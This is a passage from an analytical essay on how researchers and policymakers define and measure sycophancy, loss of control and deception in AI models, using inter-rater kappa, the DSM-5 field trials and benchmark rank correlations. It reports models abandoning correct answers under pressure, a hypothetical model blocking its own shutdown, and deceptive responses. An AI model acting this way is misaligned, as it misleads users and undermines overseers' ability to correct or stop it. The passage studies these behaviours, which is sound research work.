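| "Are you sure?" tests | The user questions a correct answer | Abandons it | The new answer is wrong |
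| Cheng and colleagues | The user's self-image is at stake | Protects it | The protection is excessive |
| Li and colleagues | The user shows a belief, preference or self-image | Shifts towards it | Epistemic integrity suffers |
| Atwell and colleagues | The user gives an opinion | Adjusts its estimate | It moves further than for someone else's opinion |

The definitions overlap somewhat. If a user insists that 7 × 8 is 54 and the model gives way, most of these researchers would call it sycophancy. Sharma's definition and the one from Li and colleagues share two of four components. This probably understates how close they are, because factual accuracy is one of the six aspects of epistemic integrity that Li and colleagues list, so their definition should cover nearly every answer that Sharma's does. Opus 5's tendency to give in on claims it could identify as incorrect fits both definitions.

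### Two answers that divide the definitions

Li and colleagues wrote 48 short conversations to try out their conditions, and two of them show where the definitions differ. In one, a user feels embarrassed after a presentation and asks the model to be reassuring but also honest. The model replies that the embarrassment makes sense, that one awkward presentation doesn't define the user's ability, and that the useful next step is to find one or two moments to improve. Li and colleagues intended this reply as an example of a non-sycophantic answer, because it responds to the user's feelings and still gives a measured assessment. A grader counting Cheng's five behaviours would probably mark the reply as showing one of them, because it validates the user's feelings.

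In the other conversation, the user says that everyone at a meeting disliked their idea, that they could tell, and that they don't want fake reassurance. The model replies that they are probably right about the reaction and should avoid pushing the idea again. Li and colleagues call this sycophantic because the model endorses a guess about other people's reactions without mentioning any other explanation. Yet the reply doesn't praise the user or improve their self-image. We also can't tell whether it meets a definition that requires a false answer, because nobody knows what the people at the meeting thought.

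Under Cheng's approach, this second answer shows one of the five behaviours, accepting the user's framing, but it hardly preserves a *positive* self-image, which is what the behaviours are supposed to measure. A reader who compared only the definitions, and not the scoring rules, would miss this mismatch.

The difference could matter in practice. A company that wanted a lower score on a test of validation and praise might train its model to reassure people less. The model might then agree more readily with users who think badly of themselves, and so become more sycophantic by the definition Li and colleagues propose.

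### The Social Sycophancy Scale

None of the studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed measured what people perceive as sycophantic. Rehani and colleagues set out to measure this with the methods psychologists use to build personality questionnaires. They drew on dictionaries and earlier research to list nine possible facets of sycophancy, including agreement, hedging, inauthenticity and deference to authority. They then wrote, with some help from ChatGPT, 30 statements about how a chatbot had behaved.

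In the first study, 291 people each read one of 16 conversations about stressful situations and rated how much they agreed with each statement. The researchers then used *factor analysis* to find groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. For example, if readers who think a chatbot flattered the user also tend to think it was eager to please, both statements may reflect a single impression. The statements fell into three groups.

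For the second study, the researchers narrowed the pool to 16 statements and used new conversations, in which the chatbot had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. Another 291 people took part. Eight statements survived, again in three groups:

- *Uncritical agreement*: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, did not disagree and did not question the user's assumptions.
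- *Obsequiousness*: it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and put getting into the user's good graces first.
- *Excitement*: it was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to engage.

A third study, with 295 readers and different conversations, largely confirmed this. A model with three related factors fitted the ratings clearly better than a one-factor model, but it fell slightly short on one standard measure of fit, apparently because two of the statements were so similar.

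Rehani and colleagues interpret the result as a single property with three parts. In support of this interpretation, they estimate that a general factor accounts for 70% of the variation in total scores in the second study and 61% in the third. This is decent evidence that the statements have something in common.

However, two of the parts, excitement and uncritical agreement, correlate at only 0.26 in the second study and 0.37 in the third. Readers who found the chatbot more obsequious tended to trust it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), while those who found it more excited tended to trust it more (0.24 and 0.25). The total score had almost no relation to trust, probably because these effects roughly cancel. Two chatbots with the same total could therefore make quite different impressions. A single score may miss further differences if Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch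 them all*, are right that sycophantic answers that read alike can correspond to different patterns inside the model.

The experiment's design may also partly explain the general factor. The sycophantic chatbots had instructions to both agree and flatter, so ratings of agreement and flattery would have risen together even if the two rarely occur together elsewhere.

The scale leaves out components that other definitions treat as central. Two of the five dictionaries mention insincerity, but the researchers removed the statements about sincerity and naturalness because they caused statistical problems in the first study. None of the eight remaining statements is about whether the user was right, because the researchers designed the scale for conversations without a correct answer. A chatbot that warmly supports a correct view will therefore tend to score higher than one that disputes it, although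 only the second chatbot has made a mistake. Researchers could all adopt the scale as an explicit operational definition, but so far it is only one of several definitions.

### Loss of control

The definitions of loss of control are in laws and policies. The EU's code of practice treats it as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code mentions possible sources such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced a new version of its framework and wrote of misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. That same month, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". One of these is loss of control of a frontier model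 that causes death or bodily injury, though the Act doesn't define control.

These texts have four main components between them:

| Component | EU code | Google DeepMind | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's control over a model fails or weakens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control means the ability to direct, modify or shut down | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model itself interferes | No | Yes | No |
| Somebody dies or is injured | No | No | Yes |

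The overlap is 2/3 between the code and Google DeepMind, 1/3 between the code and the Act, and 1/4 between Google DeepMind and the Act. The 2/3 overlap may not reflect two independent decisions, because the code and Google DeepMind use the same three verbs in the same order, and the code came out two months earlier. The wording of one may come from the other, or both may come from a common source.

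Suppose thieves steal a model and run it on their own computers. They can shut that copy down, but the developer no longer can. Whether this counts as loss of control under the EU wording depends on which humans the drafters had in mind. It doesn't fit Google DeepMind's description, because the model has done nothing to interfere. Under the California Act, it could count as "loss of control" only if somebody was hurt. Now suppose a model blocks its own shutdown for an hour, until an engineer cuts the power. This fits the EU and Google DeepMind descriptions well, but if nobody is hurt it isn't a "loss of control" incident under the California Act, although another heading might cover it.

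Some of this comes from the documents' different purposes. The code covers risks that companies should assess beforehand, while the Californian provision covers events they must report afterwards. A legislature that wants prompt reports has good reason to choose a threshold that is easy to recognise, whatever its members think loss of control is.

A framework can also address a risk without using the same phrase for it. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has no tracked category called "loss of control", but its research categories for autonomous replication and for undermining safeguards cover some of the same risks. The missing phrase is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI is unconcerned about loss of control.

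### Scores that share a name

Benchmark scores have the same problem. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and compares their scores' definitions as well as their names. Three of the benchmarks have a "safety score". In NESSiE, a model earns it by withholding information it is not supposed to reveal. In CASTLE, the score measures safety for particular users and weights each part equally. In MedSafetyBench, it is a weighted score for medical safety. A model could do well on any one of these and badly on the other two.

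Refusal rates are even easier to misread, because a high rate can be good or bad. The SafetyPrompts rate measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, while the OR-Bench rate measures how often it refuses safe ones. A model that refused everything would score 100% on both, the best possible result on SafetyPrompts and the worst possible on OR-Bench.

"Attack success rate" also varies in meaning. Some benchmarks use it for the share of attempts that get a model to break its rules, while others use it for the share of strategies that succeed at least once. If a tester makes 100 attempts, ten with each of ten strategies, and two strategies always succeed while the others always fail, both methods give 20%. If the same 20 successes were spread over all ten strategies, the first method would still give 20%, but the second would give 100%.

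Solanke argues that shared names routinely make scores look comparable when they aren't. The evidence is a set of examples, and Solanke concedes that a full count of repeated names would make the case stronger. Some of the examples are fairly harmless. "Accuracy" nearly always means the share of answers that are correct, and few readers would think that accuracy on factual questions and accuracy at following rules are the same ability. "Safety score" is more likely to mislead, because it sounds like a measure of exactly what the reader wants to know.

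People can use the same definition and still apply it differently. For over-refusal, Anthropic and OR-Bench both count refusals of harmless requests, which gives an overlap of 1, but they could still differ on which requests are harmless. The words "excessive" in Cheng's definition and "control" in the Californian Act raise the same difficulty. People can accept a definition because one of its components is vague enough for each of them to interpret differently.

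### Whether a shared word is enough

AI policy had this problem well before the current frameworks. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) examined 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. Five principles appeared in more than half of them: transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73. But the documents differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. For instance, transparency could mean explaining an automated decision or disclosing how an organisation used people's data.

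One reply is that this doesn't matter much, because people can cooperate under a shared word without sharing a definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument for this in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges with different theories of law can agree on who should win a case, and citizens can agree to protect an endangered species for different reasons. If they had to settle the theory first, they might never act. Similarly, two companies can work to make their models less sycophantic while their researchers still argue about what sycophancy is.

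A loosely defined word may help research. Li and colleagues discuss the worry that adopting a narrow definition too early would discourage people from exploring. If everyone had limited the term "sycophancy" to false factual claims, Cheng and colleagues might not have studied emotional validation under that name. Li and colleagues reply that a concept can become so broad that it explains little, and that a clear boundary still leaves room for variation within it. Batzner and colleagues would prefer more specific terms, such as "agreeableness bias" for tests that don't measure what people perceive.

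Sunstein's argument is a good defence of vague entries, but if anything it weakens the inference from a listing to an agreed definition. If people find it useful to share a word without agreeing on what it means, we should expect shared words to be common even without a shared definition. In the invented example of a framework that lists a property, the listing raised the probability of a shared definition from 30% to 36%, assuming a company would list the property 60% of the time without one. If that figure were 75%, the probability would rise only to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.70 × 0.75) ≈ 31%.

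Sunstein's judges also agree on more than a word, since they agree on who wins the case. He discusses the reverse too, where people accept a general principle but disagree about what it covers. For example, almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but we can't infer from this what they think about abortion. Without further evidence, a shared entry for "sycophancy" looks more like the agreement about murder than the agreement between the judges.

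The reply would be much stronger if researchers with different definitions still marked the same answers as sycophantic. The answers to the embarrassed speaker and to the user with the unpopular idea suggest that these researchers would sometimes disagree. But those are only two invented conversations, and most real ones may be much easier to classify.

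## Whether raters agree about cases

To find out whether people agree on which answers are sycophantic, researchers have to give several raters the same cases to label independently, then compare the labels. Psychiatrists have tested diagnoses this way for decades. AI researchers now do it with chatbot answers, often using models in place of some human raters.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two raters agree. It is easy to misread, because raters who both say "no" nearly every time will agree on most cases by chance. Suppose two raters mark 100 answers as sycophantic or not and agree on 90, then agree on 90 of another 100 answers, of which far fewer are sycophantic.

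| | Half are sycophantic | A tenth are sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 45 | 5 |
| Only rater A says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Chance agreement is what we would expect if each rater kept the same number of yeses but handed them out at random. When both say yes half the time, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the answers. When both say yes a tenth of the time, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa measures how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

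kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80 for the batch where sycophancy was common and (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44 for the batch where it was rare. The lower figure seems fair, because in that batch both raters flagged only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them had flagged, compared with 45 of 55 in the other.

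Kappa also has a drawback, because it falls as a property gets rarer even if the raters are just as accurate. Suppose two raters each label 95% of sycophantic answers and 95% of other answers correctly, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa will be about 0.81 if half the answers are sycophantic, 0.61 if a tenth are, and 0.14 if one in a hundred is. A low kappa for a rare property therefore doesn't always mean the raters did poorly, and it helps to know how common the property was in each sample before comparing two kappas.

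### Agreement within one rubric

Raters usually work from a *rubric*, a set of written instructions for labeling cases. A kappa from raters who share a rubric measures how consistently they apply it. It doesn't show whether people with another rubric would label the same cases the same way.

Suppose one laboratory trains its raters to flag answers that endorse a false belief, and another trains its raters to flag answers that flatter the user. Within each laboratory the raters agree perfectly, so kappa is 1. The two laboratories then label the same 100 answers. Each flags 20, but only 4 answers are on both lists and 64 are on neither, so the laboratories agree on 68. They would also agree on 68% by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68), so the kappa between them is 0.

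Each laboratory could truthfully report perfect agreement about sycophancy among its own raters, even though its labels match the other laboratory's no better than 20 answers picked at random would. What a high kappa shows therefore depends on whether all the raters had the same instructions. If they did, it shows that people can apply the definition, which is useful to know, but not how many researchers would accept that definition.

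### The DSM-5 field trials

Psychiatry's best-known test of this kind preceded the 2013 edition of its manual, DSM-5. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports results from eleven academic centres, each of which studied several diagnoses. Staff screened patients as they arrived and sorted them by existing diagnosis or symptoms to get enough patients with the rarer disorders. Two randomly chosen clinicians, unaware of any earlier diagnosis, then interviewed each patient on separate occasions. They conducted their usual interviews, then went through a computerised checklist of the diagnostic criteria.

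The trials produced usable figures on agreement for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and eight in children and adolescents. The researchers called agreement "very good" for five (kappa of 0.60 to 0.79), "good" for nine (0.40 to 0.59), "questionable" for six (0.20 to 0.39) and "unacceptable" for three (below 0.20). Another eight diagnoses had too few patients for a precise estimate at any centre.

| Diagnosis | Kappa | Range between centres | In the 2013 manual? |
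|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 | Yes |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.75 | Yes, with other criteria |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 | Yes |
| Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder (children) | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.49 | Yes |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One centre only | Yes |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | about 0 | −0.04 to 0.19 | No |

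We can convert these kappas into the chance that a second clinician repeats the first one's diagnosis. At the four adult centres that studied depression, clinicians diagnosed it in about 30% of patients on average. With a kappa of 0.28, a patient whom one clinician diagnosed with depression had roughly a 50% chance of getting the same diagnosis from the other (0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 0.50). If the second clinician had diagnosed depression at random at the same rate, the chance would have been 30%. For PTSD, which clinicians diagnosed in about 44% of patients, the chance of a matching diagnosis was about 82%. For generalised anxiety disorder, it was 36%.

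DSM-5 therefore included some diagnoses on which raters agreed poorly. It kept the core symptoms of major depressive disorder but dropped an earlier exception for people who had recently been bereaved. It added disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, although two of the three centres that studied it had kappas close to zero. The trials may have influenced decisions about the diagnoses with the lowest agreement. The American Psychiatric Association left out mixed anxiety-depressive disorder and put nonsuicidal self-injury, with a kappa of −0.03, among the conditions for further study.

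Borderline personality disorder shows that clinicians can agree well using a definition that isn't the official one. In the trials, they reached a kappa of 0.54 with new criteria based on personality traits. The association then kept the older criteria in the main part of the manual and moved the trait-based ones to a section on emerging models.

It is also an average of very different results from two clinics. Clinicians at a centre in Toronto reached 0.75, while those in Houston reached 0.34, and the margins of error do not overlap. The gap was even wider for mild neurocognitive disorder, a lesser decline in memory or thinking, with 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. The clinicians had the same criteria, so something else must have differed, such as the patients, the training or how thoroughly the clinicians interviewed them.

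Part of the disagreement came from patients who met the criteria for several disorders. Suppose a veteran has nightmares, low mood, constant worry and a drinking problem. One clinician diagnoses PTSD, depression, generalised anxiety disorder and alcohol use disorder, while the other diagnoses only PTSD, which they think accounts for all the symptoms. They agree on PTSD but not on the other three, even though they may have noticed the same symptoms. The researchers think this helps explain why, in Houston, PTSD had a kappa of 0.69 and depression had one of 0.25.

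The 1980 edition, DSM-III, had largely avoided the problem by ranking diagnoses. Schizophrenia, major depression and autism outranked conditions such as generalised anxiety disorder and PTSD, so a patient with the higher diagnosis could not also get the lower one. Such a rule can raise kappa by making it easier for clinicians to agree, but it also discards information, and later editions dropped much of the ranking for that reason.

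*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the journal that published the results, called the figure for depression "obviously a problem". It attributed this partly to the criteria, which cover everyone from severely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. It also noted that clinicians in the trials made each diagnosis after a single interview, with little information from anyone else. In ordinary practice, a psychiatrist sees the patient again and can change the diagnosis. Two psychiatrists who had each treated the same patient for a year might well agree more often, though the trials did not test this.

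### How much agreement is enough

A year before the results appeared, the statistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues wrote that a kappa above 0.8 for a DSM-5 diagnosis would be "almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "cause for celebration". They considered 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable. They argued that psychiatry should not have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine, and cited three studies in which doctors examined the same patients twice. Kappas ranged from 0.36 to 0.60 for spotting anaemia from the lining of the eyelid, from 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children, and from 0.07 to 0.26 for pelvic examinations.

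Robert Spitzer, who had led the work on DSM-III, objected in a letter with two colleagues, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (Spitzer, Williams and Endicott, 2012). They pointed out that psychiatric researchers had long followed Joseph Fleiss in treating any kappa below 0.4 as poor. The DSM-III trials had reached an overall kappa of 0.66 in the group of patients most comparable to those in the new trials, so clinicians could evidently do better than 0.4 in ordinary practice. They also noted that the researchers behind the skin study had described their own figures as "poor", so in their view Kraemer and colleagues were asking psychiatry to accept results that other doctors regarded as failures.

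The reply printed below the letter was mostly about the 0.66. In the DSM-III trials, clinicians chose which patients to assess, and the organisers trusted them to report every result and not to confer. Both arrangements tend to inflate kappa. The samples were also small. Only three diagnostic groups seem to have had 25 or more cases, and each of the four perfect kappas came from three cases or fewer.

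These are good reasons to doubt that agreement had collapsed since 1980, but they don't make 0.2 acceptable. The reply's positive case was that a standard should reflect the reliability of diagnoses that doctors actually find useful. Doctors may indeed find a diagnosis useful at 0.28, if the treatment is fairly safe and they will see the patient again in a fortnight. Usefulness is a different question from agreement, however. Whatever adjective we attach to 0.28, it means that two psychiatrists who use the same manual will often disagree about who has major depression. (The report on the trials eventually settled on "questionable" for this range, a less generous word than "acceptable".)

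Clinicians can agree more if they also use a standardised diagnostic interview, which specifies the questions and how to score the answers. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2026) pooled 535 kappas for such interviews from 46 studies with 8,146 participants. The overall kappa was 0.69, with 0.72 for substance use disorders and 0.65 for mental disorders. Among the mental disorders, kappas ranged from 0.55 for psychoses without a strong mood component to 0.74 for bipolar disorders.

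These figures are well above many of those from the field trials, although the patients and methods differed too much for an exact comparison. But the results varied widely between studies, and neither sample size nor the time between interviews explained the variation. Xie and colleagues conclude that standard questions alone may not be enough for consistent diagnosis. A script also makes some diagnoses more alike without settling the clinicians' underlying disagreement. If two clinicians differ on whether to ask a grieving widow how long she has felt low, a script that makes both ask will bring their diagnoses closer together, whatever they think about grief.

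### Sycophancy with human raters

The evidence on human raters and sycophancy is much thinner, and Keough (2026) has had to withdraw the main claim about agreement in one of the relevant papers, *The Granularity Gap*. Keough tested eight versions of Google's Gemini on prompts that invited flattery, agreement with mistakes or approval of bad behaviour. A model scored all 8,830 responses, and five people rated a sample of 73 as a check. In the first version, Keough reported a kappa of 0.71 among three of the raters and concluded that agreement above 0.7 confirmed that the construct was well defined.

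Keough later could not reproduce the 0.71 from the data. It appeared to come from an early draft that used three people's ratings of 18 responses, after he excluded a fourth rater who agreed with nobody. The corrected paper gives an average kappa of 0.58 between pairs of raters on whether a response was sycophantic at all. That average leaves out one pair because one rater in it gave the same label to all 18 responses that both had rated. With that pair included, the average is 0.52. For ratings of how sycophantic a response was, from 1 to 5, the average kappa is only 0.21.

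Some of the drop from 0.58 to 0.21 may come from the finer scale, since the simplest form of kappa treats ratings of 2 and 3 as complete disagreement. Keough also favoured hard cases, those on which the model judge's votes had varied, and people might agree more about ordinary responses. On the other hand, Keough was one of the five raters and three others were family members, and people who live together probably share more ideas about flattery than strangers do. He now uses the ratings only as a consistency check.

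Even if the figure of 0.71 had been sound, it would not have supported the original conclusion. All five raters used the same scale with the same descriptions, so their agreement could at most have shown that the scale was usable. In the invented example, the flattery laboratory had a kappa of 1, but its definition was no better established than the other laboratory's.

Li and colleagues are more cautious about what their pilot shows. Three annotators, two of them co-authors, separately labelled the team's 48 short conversations on each of the three conditions in its definition. The first condition was whether the user had given a cue, such as a belief or a self-image. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but easier to use with several raters.

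| Judgement | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| The user gave a cue | 80.6% | 0.46 |
| The model shifted towards it | 83.3% | 0.64 |
| Epistemic integrity suffered | 87.5% | 0.72 |
| Final label | 86.1% | 0.67 |

Chance-corrected agreement was lower on cues (whether the user had expressed a belief) than on epistemic integrity, although cues sound more like a matter of fact. This is partly because the team designed only six of the 48 conversations to lack a cue, which made chance agreement on cues high. But raw agreement was lowest on cues too. It can be hard to tell whether a question such as "Is this clear enough?" implies that the user thinks it is.

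An alpha of 0.67 for the final label is encouraging for a new rubric. But the conversations were invented, the team had written many of them as clear examples of one category or another, and two of the three annotators had helped devise the categories. Outside annotators labelling real conversations would probably agree less.

### Model judges

Reading thousands of conversations takes people a long time, so researchers often have a model apply the rubric and then compare a sample of its labels with human ones. Several recent papers report that the two match well, but they base this claim on quite different results.

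Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied spoken conversations about feminism between members of the public and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used another company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to code the transcripts for sycophancy and for rhetorical techniques such as changing the subject. They adjusted Gemini's instructions using 38 transcripts they had coded by hand, then tested it on 19 more. Its agreement averaged 92.1% with their own coding and 90.1% with a second, independent person's.

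These are raw percentages, and the study also found sycophancy in nearly every conversation. If two coders each marked 95% of transcripts as sycophantic at random, they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 90% of them, so 90% agreement on a property this common could be due to chance alone. The reported averages also cover the rhetorical techniques, some of which were presumably less common, so we can't tell from them how well the model and the humans agreed on sycophancy in particular.

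Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report a correlation instead. In their experiment, 1,500 people made economic choices, in some cases after talking to a chatbot. A model rated the conversations for flattery, agreeableness and whether the chatbot's arguments favoured the choice the user was already leaning towards, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of human research assistants. This is good support for comparing groups of conversations, which is how the researchers use the scores. It is weaker evidence about individual cases, because two raters can correlate perfectly while one always gives higher scores. If a person scores three answers 1, 2 and 3 and a model scores them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1. But if any score of 3 or more counts as sycophantic, they disagree about the first two answers.

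A strong kappa can also be misleading. In Keough's audit, the model judge agreed with the majority of the human raters on 96% of the 73 responses, with a kappa of 0.78. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the human majority on 88%. The model judge missed three of the nine responses that the human majority found sycophantic. With so few sycophantic responses, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1. On the scale from 1 to 5, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with the average human score.

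Results for deception, like those for sycophancy, depend on who is judging. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) used a small model, GPT-5 Nano, to decide whether other models' responses were deceptive. Its rubric, which runs to several pages, requires the judge to identify who would be misled, what false belief the response would create and what evidence there is that this was deliberate. Honest mistakes and openly harmful advice do not count as deception.

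When the judge flagged a response as deceptive, a majority of the human annotators agreed in 94% of cases. The judge flagged 89% of the responses that the annotators called deceptive. It was less reliable when it cleared a response, since the annotators considered about a fifth of the cleared responses deceptive. The comparison excludes items that the annotators labelled "unclear", so agreement looks higher than it would with the hardest cases included.

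Asad and colleagues then gave 600 responses and the same rubric to three other models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80, but GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached only 0.39. The researchers add that even the higher figure does not measure accuracy, because nobody has an independent record of which responses were deceptive.

### Why several models can count as one witness

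When four models use the same rubric, their matching verdicts are not independent, because the rubric already defines what counts as deception or sycophancy. The same is true of human raters, but models probably have more in common besides the rubric. Developers train them in similar ways on overlapping collections of text, so they may well make the same mistakes. If a researcher has also adjusted the instructions until the models' labels match one person's coding, their agreement with that person is partly a result of those adjustments.

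By a standard formula, if *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r* with one another, averaging their scores removes only as much error as averaging the scores of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent judges. If *r* were 0.5, for example, four judges would be equivalent to 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred would be equivalent to just under two.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. Keough's judge voted three times on each response, and its votes agreed at a kappa of more than 0.8, compared with 0.58 among the human raters, but the higher figure measures only the model's consistency with itself. When Keough had four models score the same 1,200 responses three times each, differences between the models accounted for about half of the variation that did not come from the responses, and extra votes from a single model cannot reduce that half.

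The same experiment shows how models can agree with one another but differ from people. The rubric had separate scales for how much a response flattered the user and whether it refused the request. The human raters treated these as nearly the same question, and their scores on the two scales correlated at 0.71 once both scales ran in the same direction. For the four models, which came from three companies, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.41. The original judge's correlation was only 0.07 on the responses that the human raters had seen.

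Keough takes the models' consistency as evidence that the distinction does not depend on one particular judge. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the models understand sycophancy better than the humans do. The models may have followed the written rubric more faithfully, while the human raters used an ordinary sense of the word in which giving people what they ask for is part of sucking up to them. The models also followed the rubric closely in which scores they gave. It defined only 1, 3 and 5, and all four models almost never gave a 2 or a 4. The models' scores alone would not show that the humans drew the line elsewhere.

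Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. If two models are given the same instructions and their ratings have a kappa of only 0.39, at least one of them is applying the rubric badly or the rubric allows more than one reading. The disagreement is more informative because the models' shared training should have pushed them towards the same answer.

### Three causes of disagreement

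A low kappa may mean that the raters were careless, that the criteria were vague, or that the raters disagreed about what matters. Kappa alone can't distinguish these causes, and their remedies differ, so it is worth finding out which one was responsible.

Careless raters give inconsistent answers, so the usual check is to repeat some cases or include a few with an obvious answer. If a rater gives the same answer on 95% of the repeated cases but agrees with a colleague on only 70%, carelessness can't explain most of their disagreement. The rater in Keough's panel who gave 18 responses in a row the same label may not have been careless, because few of the responses in the sample were sycophantic. Models can also be inconsistent. In the test with four judges, roughly half of the variation in scores that did not come from the responses appeared when a single model scored the same response again.

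With vague criteria, raters are fairly consistent, but they disagree mostly about particular words or kinds of case. It helps to have them judge each part of a definition separately, as Li and colleagues did. Their results suggest that the instructions on what counts as a user's cue need more work than those on epistemic integrity. The researcher can then rewrite the unclear part and give it to new raters with new cases. If agreement rises, the old wording probably caused some of the disagreement. Both the raters and the cases need to be new because people who have discussed the difficult examples may just remember the answers.

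Differences in values are harder to remove. Suppose a man shows a chatbot the speech he has written for his father's funeral tomorrow. The speech is dull, but the chatbot tells him it is moving. One rater marks this as sycophantic because the man still had an evening to improve the speech. Another doesn't, because he needed the courage to read it. Both raters know that the speech is dull and the praise was false, and each would give the same verdict next week, but they disagree about whether kindness was worth a small untruth.

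Many definitions of sycophancy contain a word that can cause this kind of disagreement. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, define one form as excessively mirroring a user's perspective, and accept that what counts as "excessive" depends on a normative interpretation. For example, a model might explain a tax cut to a conservative user in terms of personal freedom. Some people would call this good communication and others pandering, and describing the answer in more detail would not resolve the disagreement.

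A researcher can test for a difference in values by asking raters to describe what happened in a case before they judge it. If raters give the same description but opposite verdicts, and still do after the wording has improved, the likely cause is a difference in values. The evidence is stronger if the verdicts also follow a pattern, such as one group of raters always excusing comforting untruths in conversations about grief while another group never does.

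A laboratory can still get these raters to agree by adding a rule that all false praise counts as sycophantic. The rule might be sensible, and kappa would probably rise, perhaps by a lot. But the rater who excused the chatbot would only be following instructions, and would still think the chatbot was right to praise the speech.

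## Whether tests with the same name give the same results

Two laboratories can each reach an excellent kappa with their own rule for sycophancy, even if one rule is about false praise and the other is about giving in to pressure. Neither kappa shows whether a model that does badly on one test also does badly on the other. Somebody has to run the same models on both tests to find out.

This check compares how the two tests rank models. The tests might flag completely different answers and still rank the models in the same order, for instance if the same training makes a model both flatter people and give in to them. A reader who only wants to know which model is more sycophantic could then use either test. If the rankings differ, the reader's conclusion depends on which test they use.

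### Comparing two rankings

Researchers usually compare the orders with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It is 1 when two tests rank the models identically, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when the orders have nothing to do with each other. If *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then, as long as there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

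Suppose three tests of sycophancy rank the same five models.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Between tests 1 and 2, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Between tests 1 and 3, they add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Someone who chose a model using test 1 would probably be content with the model test 2 ranks first, but the model test 3 ranks first is second to last on test 1.

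Even the 0.8 is not very strong evidence. Eight of the 120 possible orderings of five models match test 1 at least this closely, so an unrelated test would match it this well about one time in fifteen. For two unrelated tests, ρ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.50 for five models, 0.41 for seven, 0.24 for 18 and 0.14 for 53.

### Traits and methods

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out a standard way to interpret such correlations. *Convergent validity* requires tests of the same property to agree. *Discriminant validity* requires them to agree more with one another than with tests of other properties. If a sycophancy test ranked models in the same order as a spelling test, we should doubt that it measured sycophancy, however well it matched other sycophancy tests.

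Two tests can also agree just because they use the same method. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring each of several properties, which they called traits, by several methods, and comparing all the correlations in one matrix. Suppose two schools each measure how disruptive and how careless their pupils are, using a questionnaire for teachers and an observer who counts incidents.

| Average correlation between | School A | School B |
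|---|---|---|
| Same property, different method | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Different property, same method | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Different property, different method | 0.15 | 0.10 |

School A's measurements look sound. In School B, a teacher's rating of how disruptive a pupil is predicts the same teacher's rating of the pupil's carelessness much better than it predicts the observer's count. The teachers may be giving pupils they dislike poor marks for everything. If School B had measured only disruptiveness, with two questionnaires, the results would have matched well and nobody would have noticed the problem.

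### Fifty-six benchmarks

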